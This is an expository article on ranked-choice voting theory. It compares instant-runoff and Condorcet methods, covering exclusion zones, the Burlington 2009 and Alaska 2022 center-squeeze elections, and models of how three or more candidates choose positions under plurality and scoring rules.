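*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) points out that, apart from ties, instant-runoff voting never elects a candidate who would lose to each of the others, because the winner has to win the last two-way vote. Plurality voting elects such a candidate when it elects D. With three candidates, full rankings and single-peaked preferences, instant-runoff voting also never elects the candidate whom the most voters rank last. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, and if a candidate at one end wins the last round, a majority must rank the candidate at the other end last.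 By other measures of weakness, such as the total distance between a candidate and the voters, the weakest of three candidates can win. This happens at most 5 percent of the time in most of the paper's models, but more than 20 percent of the time in some extremely polarized electorates.

The advantage of Condorcet methods over instant-runoff voting also depends on how voters fill in their ballots. In simulations based on American survey data, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) found that Condorcet winners were much closer to the median voter than instant-runoff winners, and concluded that reformers worried about polarization should prefer Condorcet methods. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* repeats the comparison with less ideal voters. The table gives the winners' average distance from the median voter in that paper's four-candidate elections with two-peaked electorates.

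| Voters' behaviour | Condorcet method | Instant runoff | How much farther under instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks all four candidates | 0.101 | 0.142 | 40.6% |
| Voters misjudge candidates' positions | 0.101 | 0.141 | 39.6% |
| Voters far from every candidate stay home | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30.0% |
| Some voters, chosen at random, rank only one or two | 0.129 | 0.152 | 17.8% |
| Voters rank only candidates within 0.26 of them | 0.144 | 0.148 | 2.8% |
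| Misjudgment, abstention and the 0.26 limit together | 0.173 | 0.183 | 5.8% |

The gap nearly vanishes when voters leave distant candidates off their ballots, mainly because the Condorcet method gets worse. A middle candidate beats a right-wing rival with the help of left-wing voters who rank her second or third. If those voters list only the left-wing candidate, their ballots don't show that they prefer the middle candidate to the right-wing one.

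With the limit of 0.26, about a third of ballots name a single candidate, roughly the rate in American ranked-ballot elections. But nobody knows whether voters stop ranking because of distance, and the assumption matters because random short ballots leave a much larger gap. Voters might also rank more candidates under a Condorcet method, although according to the study, there is no strong reason to expect it. In one set of simulations for Michigan, the two rules chose different winners about 35 percent of the time even though the average distances were close.

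### More than one dimension

The exclusion zone for uniform voters disappears if politics has a second dimension. Tomlinson and colleagues proved in 2025 that when voters are spread uniformly over a rectangle or a higher-dimensional box, instant-runoff voting has no exclusion zone except the whole space. The result holds whether voters measure distance in a straight line or by adding up the differences on each issue.

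The proof starts at the centre, which beats every other position in a two-way vote and must therefore belong to every exclusion zone. If a candidate in the zone runs, the position of any candidate who can win must also be in the zone. A chain of elections can then show that the zone extends farther out. If it reaches a corner, it must be the whole space, because a corner can lose a two-way vote to any other position.

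For a square with sides of length 1 and straight-line distances, four elections are enough. The example positions below satisfy the conditions in the proof.

| Position already in the zone | Its rivals | Its share | Rivals' shares | Position added to the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5), (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.9) | 16% | 21% each | (0.5, 0.1) |
| (0.5, 0.1) | (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5) | 30% | 35% each | (0, 0.5) |
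| (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.18), (0, 0.82) | 32% | 34% each | (0, 0.82) |
| (0, 0.82) | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 31.7% | 32.6% and 35.7% | (0, 0) |

In each election, the candidate already in the zone is eliminated first. The remaining candidates are placed symmetrically, so the candidate at the new position can win on a tie-break, and an exclusion zone has to hold however ties are broken.

On a line, a candidate has at most two neighbours, and with uniform voters they can hold her below a third of the vote only if they are close enough together. On a square, four rivals can surround a candidate at the centre and leave her with 16 percent of the vote, even though each is 0.4 away. The theorem means that no region short of the whole square guarantees a winner from inside it. It does not imply that a candidate at a corner can beat one at the centre in a single election, or that extreme winners are common.

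Less regular spaces can still have exclusion zones. One of Tomlinson and colleagues' examples is a long, narrow strip with a large triangle of voters at one end and a small triangle at the other, where distance is the sum of the differences on each issue. The exclusion zone covers everything except the far part of the small end. About 61 percent of voters are in the large triangle, and all of them prefer any candidate in the zone to any candidate outside it. The last candidate left in the zone therefore has a majority, so no candidate outside it can beat her.

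The same paper also replaces the line with a network, where people vote for the candidate the fewest links away. Checking whether a given group is an exclusion zone is then computationally hard in general, and *A Tractability Boundary for Exclusion Zones in Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) examines which networks make it hard. Tomlinson and colleagues used an approximate method on friendship networks from 56 American middle schools and found probable zones in 33 of them. These zones contained 95 percent of the students on average. The few students outside them, mostly on the fringes of the network, had almost no chance of winning against someone in the zone.

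## Ranked-ballot elections in which a middle candidate lost

Some election offices publish an anonymous record of every ranked ballot. Anyone can then count how many voters ranked one candidate above another and find the Condorcet winner, even if that candidate was eliminated in the first round. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in 1,936 elections.

| Country | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
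|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| Australia | 328 | 328 |

The American set consists of 28 officer elections of the American Psychological Association and public elections from 2004 to 2024. Most of the Scottish elections filled several council seats at once, but voters ranked the candidates in the same way.

In a one-dimensional model where every voter ranks all the candidates, there is always a Condorcet winner, apart from ties. These counts agree with the model, but they are weak evidence for it, because a large electorate that ranked three candidates at random would still have a Condorcet winner about 91 percent of the time. The two American exceptions are cycles. In one of them, a 2022 Oakland school board race, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

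### How often the Condorcet winner loses

In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) collected 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. Of these, 181 had a Condorcet winner, and instant-runoff voting elected that candidate in 179. The exceptions (1.1 percent) were Burlington's 2009 mayoral election and Alaska's special House election of August 2022. At least 100 other American elections ended with a first-round majority. A candidate with such a majority is the Condorcet winner and wins at once, so including these elections would lower the rate to 0.7 percent or less.

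*Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, a larger 2025 study from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, covers about 4,000 elections, some 2,000 of them political. It found that instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods chose the same winner in the vast majority of elections.

The model with random candidates predicts far more failures. With three candidates and uniformly distributed voters, the middle candidate comes last in 4/9 of elections. In 1/4 of elections she comes last while a rival has a majority. Subtracting these leaves 7/36 of elections, or 19 percent, in which she is the Condorcet winner but is eliminated first. Half of the model's elections have no first-round majority, and the failure rate among those is 39 percent, which is the figure to compare with 1.1 percent.

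Real candidates are not random draws from the electorate. Many races probably have only two strong contenders, with a third too far behind to be the Condorcet winner. The American sample is also unusual because two thirds of its 182 elections come from New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland. The 41 from New York are party primaries, where left-right position may matter less than it does in contests between parties. A low overall rate therefore does not show that the risk is low when three serious candidates represent the left, the middle and the right.

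### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, had three strong parties. Mayor Bob Kiss belonged to the Progressive Party, which was to the left of the Democrats. Andy Montroll was the Democrat and Kurt Wright the Republican. The first-round figures below come from RCVis' *Burlington 2009 Mayoral Election*. The second-round figures come from the ballot table in Graham-Squire and McCune, which differs from the official count by a few votes.

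| Candidate | First choices | Three candidates left | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 2,951 (32.9%) | 3,297 | 4,061 |
| Kiss | 2,585 (28.8%) | 2,982 | 4,313 |
| Montroll | 2,063 (23.0%) | 2,554 | – |
| Dan Smith, independent | 1,306 (14.6%) | – | – |
| James Simpson and write-ins | 71 (0.8%) | – | – |

Montroll was eliminated, 428 votes behind Kiss. Yet Gierzynski (2024), in *Instant Runoff Voting*, counts 4,067 voters who ranked Montroll above Kiss and 3,477 who ranked Kiss above Montroll. Montroll also beat Wright head-to-head, 4,597 to 3,668.

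Wright was a spoiler, because Montroll would have won without him. But instant-runoff voting did at least avoid electing Wright, who would have won under plurality voting despite losing head-to-head to each of the other two candidates. FairVote, which campaigns for instant-runoff voting, stressed in *Burlington Holds Second Highly Successful Instant Runoff Voting Election* that Montroll's supporters heavily preferred Kiss to Wright, and the ballots confirm this, by 1,332 to 767. The city nevertheless repealed instant-runoff voting after the election.

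Gierzynski is mistaken that the 1,513 Wright supporters who preferred Montroll to Kiss would have done better to stay home. At least 744 of them would have had to do so for Wright to fall behind Montroll. Montroll led Kiss by only 590 votes with all of them voting, so Kiss would still have won. If 372 of them had instead ranked Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated and Montroll would have won.

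### Alaska, August 2022

In 2022, Alaska held its first statewide instant-runoff election to replace Don Young, a Republican congressman who had died in office. From left to right, the candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) gives the counts.

| Candidate | First choices | Final round |
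|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 (40.2%) | 91,266 |
| Palin | 58,973 (31.3%) | 86,026 |
| Begich | 53,810 (28.5%) | – |

Begich was eliminated after finishing 5,163 votes behind Palin. Of his ballots, 27,053 transferred to Palin, 15,467 transferred to Peltola, and 11,290 ranked no one else. But Begich would have won head-to-head against both Peltola, by 87,859 to 79,451, and Palin, by 101,217 to 63,618. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) also uses the ballot records to identify him as the Condorcet winner.

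Peltola could even have lost the seat by gaining support. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, suppose that 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would then have finished last, her remaining ballots would have gone mostly to Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451.

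They also point out that the race was unusual. Two Republicans divided the vote in a state that usually elects a Republican, Palin was a polarizing national figure, and a fourth candidate had withdrawn. Voters may have disliked Palin as much for personal reasons as for her position on the line.

The same three candidates ran again in November, along with a fourth who got less than 2 percent. Palin again finished ahead of Begich, by about 5,000 votes, so there is little sign that Republicans had switched to the candidate with the better chance. But Peltola's support had grown, probably because turnout was higher, and this time she was the Condorcet winner.

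### How well the ballots fit a line

If Montroll and Begich were each in the middle of a line that all voters shared, no voter would rank either of them last. The table counts an unranked candidate as last when a ballot ranks the other two. For Burlington, it covers only the three leading candidates.

| Ballots | Burlington | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Name only one of the three | 2,312 (26.2%) | 56,309 (29.9%) |
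| Rank the left candidate last | 2,280 (25.8%) | 61,102 (32.4%) |
| Rank the middle candidate last | 866 (9.8%) | 8,297 (4.4%) |
| Rank the right candidate last | 3,375 (38.2%) | 62,874 (33.3%) |
| Total | 8,833 | 188,582 |

Among ballots that give a full ranking, 13 percent in Burlington and 6 percent in Alaska contradict the left-right order by ranking the middle candidate last. If rankings were random, 33 percent would. No other order of the candidates fits the ballots as well, so the middle candidate is the same whether inferred from the ballots or from party labels.

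The contradictory ballots also did not cause either defeat. Without them, Montroll would still have been eliminated by 57 votes and Begich by 1,511, and Kiss and Peltola would still have won.

Ballots that name only one candidate fit any line, but they do not show whom the voter would choose if that candidate were absent. A shared line implies that every Wright voter prefers Montroll to Kiss and that every Palin voter prefers Begich to Peltola. The next table compares the two-way votes on that assumption with those on the actual ballots, excluding ballots with no preference between the pair.

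| Two-way vote | Middle candidate's share on a shared line | Share on the actual ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Montroll against Kiss | 66.2% | 53.9% |
| Montroll against Wright | 62.7% | 55.6% |
| Begich against Peltola | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Begich against Palin | 68.7% | 61.4% |

The one-dimensional model predicts the right winner each time but overstates the margin, mostly because of the short ballots, which leave some candidates unranked. Those ballots probably don't hide a different Condorcet winner. There are too few of them to reverse Montroll's lead over Wright or Begich's over Palin. To overtake Montroll, Kiss would have needed the support of 73 percent of the voters who named only Wright, but 25 percent of Wright's other supporters preferred Kiss to Montroll. To overtake Begich, Peltola would have needed 70 percent of those who named only Palin, but just 10 percent of Palin's other supporters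 preferred Peltola to Begich.

When McCune and Wilson study real elections, they fill in short ballots proportionally, assuming that voters who named only one candidate had the same second preferences as that candidate's other supporters. Under this assumption, Montroll would beat Kiss and Begich would beat Peltola, each with about 57 percent. If those voters had no second preference, the margins are the actual ones. The center squeeze is a good explanation of both defeats under either assumption, though a candidate's personal appeal can also be the reason few voters rank them last.

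### Simulated elections in the American states

Two failures are too few to show which electorates are most at risk. *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) therefore simulates elections in every state, using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. It places voters by how strongly they identify with a party, with strong Democrats at the far left, strong Republicans at the far right and people who lean toward neither party in the middle.

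Each simulated election had four candidates, the number that Alaska's system allows in a general election. They were drawn at random from the voters. Every voter took part, knew where all four candidates stood, and ranked them from nearest to farthest. As the previous section noted, Condorcet winners across 100,000 elections per state were closer to the median voter than instant-runoff winners, especially in states with two large partisan camps.

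The result depends partly on treating strong partisans as extremists. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* objects that a voter far to the left may feel little attachment to the Democrats, and instead places voters by how liberal or conservative they call themselves. It still finds a similar gap when voters rank every candidate. The table gives average distances from the median in its four-candidate elections with two-peaked electorates.

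| State | Condorcet winner | Instant-runoff winner | How much farther under instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.134 | 0.189 | 41% |
| Alaska | 0.097 | 0.132 | 36% |
| Vermont | 0.059 | 0.067 | 14% |

The gap is largest in states whose voters are widely spread and evenly balanced between left and right, as the theory of exclusion zones would suggest. But using random candidates is a serious limitation, because no party nominates them, no primary removes the weaker ones, and none of them adjusts her position to the voting rule. The ballot records suggest that this kind of model greatly exaggerates how often the rules disagree in practice.

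### Short ballots and untested rules

In the same study, the gap nearly disappears if voters leave distant candidates off their ballots, but not if they shorten their ballots at random (see the previous section). Alaska offers some support for the assumption that voters leave off distant candidates, since 36 percent of Palin's voters and 31 percent of Peltola's named nobody else, compared with 21 percent of Begich's. But Palin had urged her supporters to name only her. In Burlington the figures were 39 percent for Wright, 19 percent for Kiss and 18 percent for Montroll, so only one of the two outer candidates, Wright, had a much higher share than Montroll.

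When the study combines short ballots, abstention and misjudged positions, Condorcet methods no longer produce the most moderate winners in any state. In its two-peaked electorates with four candidates, Bucklin voting does best in 29 states, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Bucklin adds second choices to first choices, then third choices, until a candidate has a majority. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, does best in 21 states, and instant-runoff voting does best only in Vermont.

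*A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025) simulates more than half a million Senate elections based on a different national survey and reaches a different result. Some of its scenarios also include short ballots, yet Condorcet methods consistently outperformed instant-runoff voting, which ranked near the bottom with plurality voting on every measure. It is therefore too early to say that realistic ballots remove the advantage of Condorcet methods.

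Parsons and Hutchinson (2025), in *Reform for Realists*, object that the comparison sets the record of a rule in use against the hypothetical performance of one that governments have not tested. Under a Condorcet method, campaigns might ask their supporters to rank fewer candidates. In Alaska, if about 8,500 more Palin supporters had ranked only her, Peltola would have become the Condorcet winner. That would not have helped Palin, but she might have taken the risk if she was otherwise certain to lose to Begich.

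The public might also object to the winners under a Condorcet method. With three candidates, whenever that method and instant-runoff voting disagree, the Condorcet winner has the fewest first-choice votes. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, defend such winners, arguing that a majority's choice should prevail and that a compromise is better than either of two opposing extremes. Instant-runoff voting is the only ranked rule now used in American political elections, so nobody knows how voters and candidates there would respond to a Condorcet method. Parsons and Hutchinson recommend studying private organizations that use one, then trying it in cities before states adopt it.

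## How three or more candidates choose their positions

A candidate squeezed between two rivals has good reason to move, and her move may give the others reason to move too. Two candidates who want to win both settle at the median, but three or more may never settle. If they do, the outcome can depend on details that matter little in a two-candidate race, such as how voters choose between candidates at the same position.

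### Three candidates under plurality voting

Suppose three candidates choose positions at the same time and voters are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Each candidate wants the largest possible lead over her strongest rival or, if she is behind, the smallest possible deficit. Then no set of positions is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts with all three candidates at the same position, where each gets a third of the vote. At least half the voters are on one side of them. A candidate who moves slightly to that side gets almost all of those voters, leaves the other two to share the rest, and wins.

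If the candidates do not all share one position, at least one of the two outermost positions has only one candidate. If she moves toward her nearest rival, she keeps all the voters behind her and gains some of those in between, while no rival gains any, so her margin improves. Some candidate therefore wants to move in every possible arrangement.

For example, candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 get 35, 30 and 35 percent. If the outer two move to 0.4 and 0.6, they get 45 percent each and leave the middle candidate with 10. She can jump over her left-hand rival to 0.39, where she gets 39.5 percent. The rival at 0.4 is now in the middle with 10.5 percent, and can get 39.5 percent by jumping to 0.61. Each jump pushes the outer positions slightly farther apart. Once the outer candidates are at 1/4 and 3/4, jumping no longer gains votes, but the outer candidates would then gain by moving inward again.

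Campbell and Ackland (2026), in *A computational model of spatial politics*, simulated this kind of competition with parties that try small random moves and usually keep those that win votes. With uniform voters, the parties' average distance from the centre was 0.07 with two parties, 0.34 with three and 0.37 with four or five. A party between two others neither gains nor loses votes by moving within the gap, so it wanders until it can leap over a neighbour. Downs thought a party would lose credibility by leaping over a rival. When the simulation rules out such leaps, the average distance for three parties rises to 0.43.

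Three candidates who each want as many votes as possible have an equilibrium if they choose their positions at random. Avner Shaked showed in 1982 that each can draw her position uniformly from the interval between 1/4 and 3/4. Against two rivals who do this, every position in the interval gets a third of the vote on average, so none is better than another. But Osborne (1993) points out in *Candidate Positioning and Entry in a Political Competition* that voters may distrust a candidate who picks her platform at random.

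The result also depends on candidates caring about their margins. Suppose they care only about their chance of winning, and stand at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The candidate at 0.4 wins with 50 percent of the vote, and the other two get 25 percent each. If one of the losers moves to just left of 0.4, she gets almost 40 percent, but the remaining candidate at 0.6 wins with 50 percent. If she moves to just right of 0.6, she also gets almost 40 percent, but the candidate at 0.4 still wins. Neither loser can win from any position, so neither has a reason to move, and the original positions are an equilibrium.

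With two candidates, getting more votes always improves a candidate's result. Osborne objects to assuming that candidates maximize votes when there are three or more, because maximizing votes can then conflict with winning. With nine voters, a vote maximizer would rather get four votes and lose to a rival with five than get three votes and beat three rivals with two each.

### Pairs of candidates

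In 1987, the political scientist Gary Cox worked out the equilibria for three or more candidates when voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. He assumed that each candidate first maximizes their margin over their strongest rival, then over the next strongest, and so on. If the number of candidates, k, is odd and at least three, there is no equilibrium unless candidates randomize. If k is even and at least four, there is exactly one equilibrium, with two candidates at each of the positions 1/k, 3/k, 5/k and so on up to (k − 1)/k.

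With four candidates, two must share each outermost position, a and b, because a candidate alone there would gain votes by moving inward. The two candidates at a split the voters to their left, who are a fraction a of the electorate, and the voters between a and the midpoint, who are a fraction (b − a)/2. Either candidate can take nearly all the voters on one side by moving slightly in that direction. The move gains no votes only if the two groups are the same size, so a = (b − a)/2. The same argument for the pair at b gives 1 − b = (b − a)/2. The solution is a = 1/4 and b = 3/4, and each candidate gets 25 percent of the vote.

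The table shows what happens if one of the candidates at 1/4 moves farther.

| Her new position | Her share | Candidate still at 1/4 | Each other candidate at 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 37.5% | 18.75% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% | 50% | 16.7% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 50% | 15% |

Her former partner gains votes in every case. Even if the mover goes to the median and keeps her 25 percent, she loses an election that would otherwise have been a four-way tie.

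In this equilibrium the winner is always 0.25 from the median, which is the average distance for a candidate at a random position. Six candidates stand in pairs at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. When the number of candidates is even and larger than six, they spread evenly over the whole line, much as the voters do. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds a similar pattern when candidates far outnumber voters, with candidates matching individual voters' ideal points instead of gathering at the median. Most political elections have far more voters than candidates, so that result does not apply to them.

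With five candidates, whether a set of positions is an equilibrium can depend on the candidates' aims. Suppose two stand at 1/6, one at 1/2 and two at 5/6. The middle candidate gets a third of the vote, and the others get a sixth each. Nobody can increase her own vote by moving, so this is an equilibrium for candidates who care only about votes. But a candidate at 1/6 who moves slightly inward keeps her sixth of the vote and takes some votes from the middle candidate. This reduces her deficit, so the positions are not an equilibrium for Cox's candidates.

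### Candidates at the same position

Cox assumes that candidates at the same position share their votes equally, as they would if voters chose among them at random. Tomlinson and colleagues show in *Replicating Electoral Success* that Cox's conclusion depends heavily on this assumption.

An alternative assumption is that when candidates share a position, one of them, chosen at random, gets all the voters the position attracts from the left, and another gets all those from the right. Any other candidates there get no votes. This would happen if candidates tried to take the same position but ended up a tiny distance apart, and voters noticed the difference.

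Suppose three candidates are at 0.5 and one moves to 0.4, where she gets 45 percent of the vote. If the other two split the remaining votes equally, they get 27.5 percent each and she wins. If one of them instead gets the remaining voters to the left of 0.5 and the other gets those to the right, they get 5 and 50 percent, and she loses.

Under the left-right division, it is therefore an equilibrium for all candidates to stand at the median, however many there are. Four candidates can also be in equilibrium in pairs at x and 1 − x, for any x from 1/4 to 1/2, which includes Cox's pairs at 1/4 and 3/4. The assumption about how voters divide among identical candidates thus determines whether the model rules out convergence or allows it as one of many equilibria.

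Ties between candidates at different positions can also matter. In *Sequential entry into electoral competition when the possibility of ties is limited*, Osborne (2024) rules out such ties in a game where politicians decide in turn whether to run. Exactly two politicians enter, both at the median if that position is available.

### Why uniform voters are a special case

Cox's pairs also depend on the exact distribution of voters. In Osborne's 1993 paper, each politician can stay out of the race. She prefers winning to tying, tying with one other candidate to staying out, and staying out to losing. No voter distribution has an equilibrium without randomization when there are three potential candidates, and almost none does when there are four or more.

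The proof supposes that there is an equilibrium with k candidates and works from left to right.

1. Every candidate gets exactly 1/k of the vote. Anyone with less than another candidate would lose, and would prefer to stay out.
2. The leftmost position has two candidates. One alone would move inward and win. If there were three or more, their combined share would be at least 3/k, so one side would have more than 1/k of the voters, and one of the candidates could win by moving slightly to that side.
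3. The same reasoning requires the pair to have exactly 1/k of the voters on each side. The leftmost position is therefore the point with 1/k of the voters to its left, written F<sup>−1</sup>(1/k), and the boundary with the next position is at F<sup>−1</sup>(2/k).
4. A boundary is halfway between the positions on either side of it, so the next position must be 2F<sup>−1</sup>(2/k) − F<sup>−1</sup>(1/k).
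5. Two candidates can stand there only if it also has equal numbers of their voters on each side, which requires it to be exactly F<sup>−1</sup>(3/k). For almost every distribution it is not, so only one candidate can stand there.
6. Repeating the argument leaves one candidate at each later position, including the rightmost. But the rightmost position also needs two candidates, so there is no equilibrium.

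With three potential candidates, there is no equilibrium. If all three ran, the leftmost and rightmost positions would each need two candidates, which would take four. If two ran together at the median, the third could enter just to one side of them and win. If only one ran, another could enter at the same position and tie.

The contradiction does not arise when voters are uniformly distributed, because the points F<sup>−1</sup>(1/k), F<sup>−1</sup>(2/k) and F<sup>−1</sup>(3/k) are then evenly spaced. The position in step 4 is 4/k − 1/k = 3/k, as step 5 requires, and the same pattern continues along the line.

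In the lopsided electorate used earlier, half the voters are between 0 and 0.28 and half are between 0.28 and 1. With four candidates, the left-hand pair must stand at 0.14 and the boundary between the pairs must be at 0.28, which puts the right-hand pair at 0.42. Each candidate would get 25 percent of the vote. But 9.7 percent of the electorate is between the boundary and 0.42, while 40.3 percent is to the right of 0.42, so either member of the right-hand pair could win by moving slightly to the right. That pair would have to stand at 0.64 to divide the right half of the electorate equally, but this would move the boundary to the right, and the left-hand pair would no longer have equal numbers of voters on its two sides.

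Four candidates can be in equilibrium in some symmetric electorates, because the first and third quartiles are equally far from the median. In the single-peaked Beta(2,2) electorate, for example, two candidates at 0.326 and two at 0.674 are in equilibrium. Osborne finds that when the density of voters rises and then falls, four candidates can be in equilibrium only if the density is symmetric and its peak is not too high, and five or more candidates never can.

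There may be no equilibrium even when candidates cannot stay out of the race. Osborne shows that if three or more candidates must all run, and each maximizes her margin over her strongest rival, there is no equilibrium for almost any single-peaked distribution of voters. Cox had conjectured this in 1990.

In the model, each candidate decides whether to move by assuming that nobody will respond, so these results do not imply that real candidates keep moving forever. Osborne thinks the assumption is unreasonable, because a move may bring a new candidate into the race.

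### Voting rules and the incentive to spread out

Under plurality voting, candidates at the same position have a strong incentive to separate, because only first choices count. Other rules give weight to second and later choices. In a scoring rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and each rank earns a fixed number of points. *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) sets first place at 1 point and last place at 0. With four candidates, plurality voting gives 1, 0, 0 and 0 points, and the Borda count gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Negative voting, in which each person votes against one candidate, gives 1, 1, 1 and 0.

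Cox's threshold, written Q\*, is the largest group of voters that all the candidates can ignore in equilibrium. To calculate it, suppose there are only two positions, Left and Right, and all K candidates choose Right. A share Q of the electorate prefers Left. If one candidate moves to Left, those voters rank her first and everyone else ranks her last, so she gets an average of Q points per voter.

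Each ballot awards s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>K</sub> points in total. The average candidate therefore gets this sum divided by K. The candidates still at Right all do equally well, so the one who moved loses if her score is below that average. The threshold is

$$Q^* = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_K}{K}.$$

Suppose four candidates compete under plurality voting, and 30 percent of voters prefer Left while the rest prefer Right. If one candidate moves to Left and the other three are at Right, she wins with 30 percent of the vote, because the others split the remaining 70 percent and get 23.3 percent each. Under negative voting, where each voter votes against one candidate, a candidate alone at Left can lose even if 70 percent of voters prefer Left. The 30 percent who prefer Right all vote against her, while the other 70 percent divide their negative votes among the three candidates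 at Right, who receive 23.3 percent each.

Approval voting lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, so it is not a scoring rule with fixed points for each rank. In this example, Left voters approve of the one candidate at Left, and Right voters approve of all the others. The Left candidate gets Q and each of her rivals gets 1 − Q, so the threshold is 1/2.

The same reasoning applies when voters are spread uniformly along a line. If all the candidates are at x and one moves slightly to the right, a share 1 − x of the electorate ranks her first and the rest rank her last. If she moves slightly to the left, a share x ranks her first. It is therefore an equilibrium for all the candidates to stand at x only if neither x nor 1 − x exceeds Q\*. *Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules* (Cahan, McCabe-Dansted and Slinko, 2013) states Cox's theorem in an equivalent form.

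| Rule | Threshold with four candidates | Threshold with ten candidates | Where four candidates can all stand together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/4 | 1/10 | Nowhere |
| Borda | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Approval | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Negative voting | 3/4 | 9/10 | Anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 |

Myerson considers a threshold of 1/2 ideal for electing a single winner, because a candidate with a minority position can win when the threshold is lower, and all the candidates can ignore a majority when it is higher. He applies this to Brazil's legislative elections, where candidates of the same party compete for seats and each voter votes for only one of them. With many candidates the threshold is low, and candidates do tend to build narrow personal followings instead of appealing to the whole party. Myerson suggests that approval voting within each party would bring their positions closer together.

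*Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems* (Cox 1990) extends the comparison to elections with several seats. When voters cannot give a candidate more than one vote, giving each voter more votes pulls candidates toward the centre, as does reducing the number of seats per district.

A low threshold rules out a common position, but separate positions may not be stable either. For example, a rule that gives four candidates 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 points has a threshold of 0.375, so they cannot all stand together. If they stand in two pairs, one of them can move into the gap between the pairs. As she moves closer to the opposite pair, she keeps the same number of first places but trades some third places for second places, which are worth more. This rule therefore has no equilibrium with uniform voters unless candidates randomize. Plurality voting allows separate pairs because second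 and third places are both worth nothing.

By the same argument, the median is the only equilibrium for four candidates under the Borda count. Cahan and colleagues show more generally that rules whose points fall fastest near the top have no equilibrium, except for some rules derived from Borda. According to *Electoral Competition under Best-Worst Voting Rules* (2016), a complete classification of the scoring rules that allow equilibria was an open problem.

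The threshold also assumes that voters take all the candidates equally seriously. If voters under plurality rule ignore a newcomer because they expect her to lose, she may gain little by appealing to a neglected minority.

### Candidates who copy past winners

In *Replicating Electoral Success*, candidates imitate past winners instead of choosing positions strategically. Each generation consists of many plurality elections with k candidates each. Every candidate copies the position of a winner drawn at random from the previous generation's elections. Voters are uniformly distributed, and the candidates' initial positions follow a continuous distribution that is symmetric around 1/2. Two candidates then almost never share the same position, so the rule for dividing votes at a shared position doesn't matter.

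Tomlinson and colleagues prove that candidates converge on the centre when each election has two, three or four of them, provided that some start arbitrarily close to the centre. Candidates do not converge there when each election has five or more.

With two candidates per election, positions converge on the centre very quickly. If the starting positions are uniform, 80 percent of candidates are more than 0.1 from the centre. A winner can be that far out only if both candidates in her election are, so the share falls to 64 percent after one generation, 41 percent after two and less than 3 percent after four.

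The change at five is easiest to see when all the candidates start between 1/4 and 3/4. As the section on plurality voting explained, only the leftmost or rightmost candidate can then win. A candidate at 1/2 therefore wins only if all her k − 1 rivals are on the same side of her, which again has probability 2 × (1/2)<sup>k−1</sup> = (1/2)<sup>k−2</sup>.

An average candidate wins one election in k. If candidates at 1/2 win more often than that, their position becomes more common in the next generation, and if they win less often, it becomes rarer. The density of candidates at 1/2 changes by the ratio of their chance of winning to 1/k, which is

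$$k\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k-2}.$$

The winners also stay between 1/4 and 3/4 and remain symmetrically distributed, so the same factor applies in every generation.

| Candidates per election | Chance of winning at 1/2 | Factor per generation | Density at 1/2 after ten generations, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.009 |
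| 6 | 1/16 | 0.375 | 0.00005 |

With four candidates, the candidates still converge toward 1/2, even though the density of candidates at exactly 1/2 never changes. They gather in two peaks, one on each side of 1/2, that slowly move toward it. With five or more candidates, the central region empties. If the initial positions are uniform between 1/4 and 3/4, the density between 0.34 and 0.66 falls to zero.

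When some candidates start farther out, the factor no longer applies exactly, but five or more candidates still cannot converge. If they nearly converged, almost all would be between 1/4 and 3/4, where only the outermost candidates win. Later generations would then copy those outer positions and stop moving toward the centre.

#### Simulations and runners-up

In simulations with five, six or seven candidates per election, positions tend to form two clusters near 1/4 and 3/4. Cox's four-candidate equilibrium has the same positions, although the candidates in this model don't plan ahead. The simulations keep the distribution symmetric by reflecting some copied positions across the centre. Without that adjustment, the pattern is less reliable with six or more candidates, and clusters can move or disappear.

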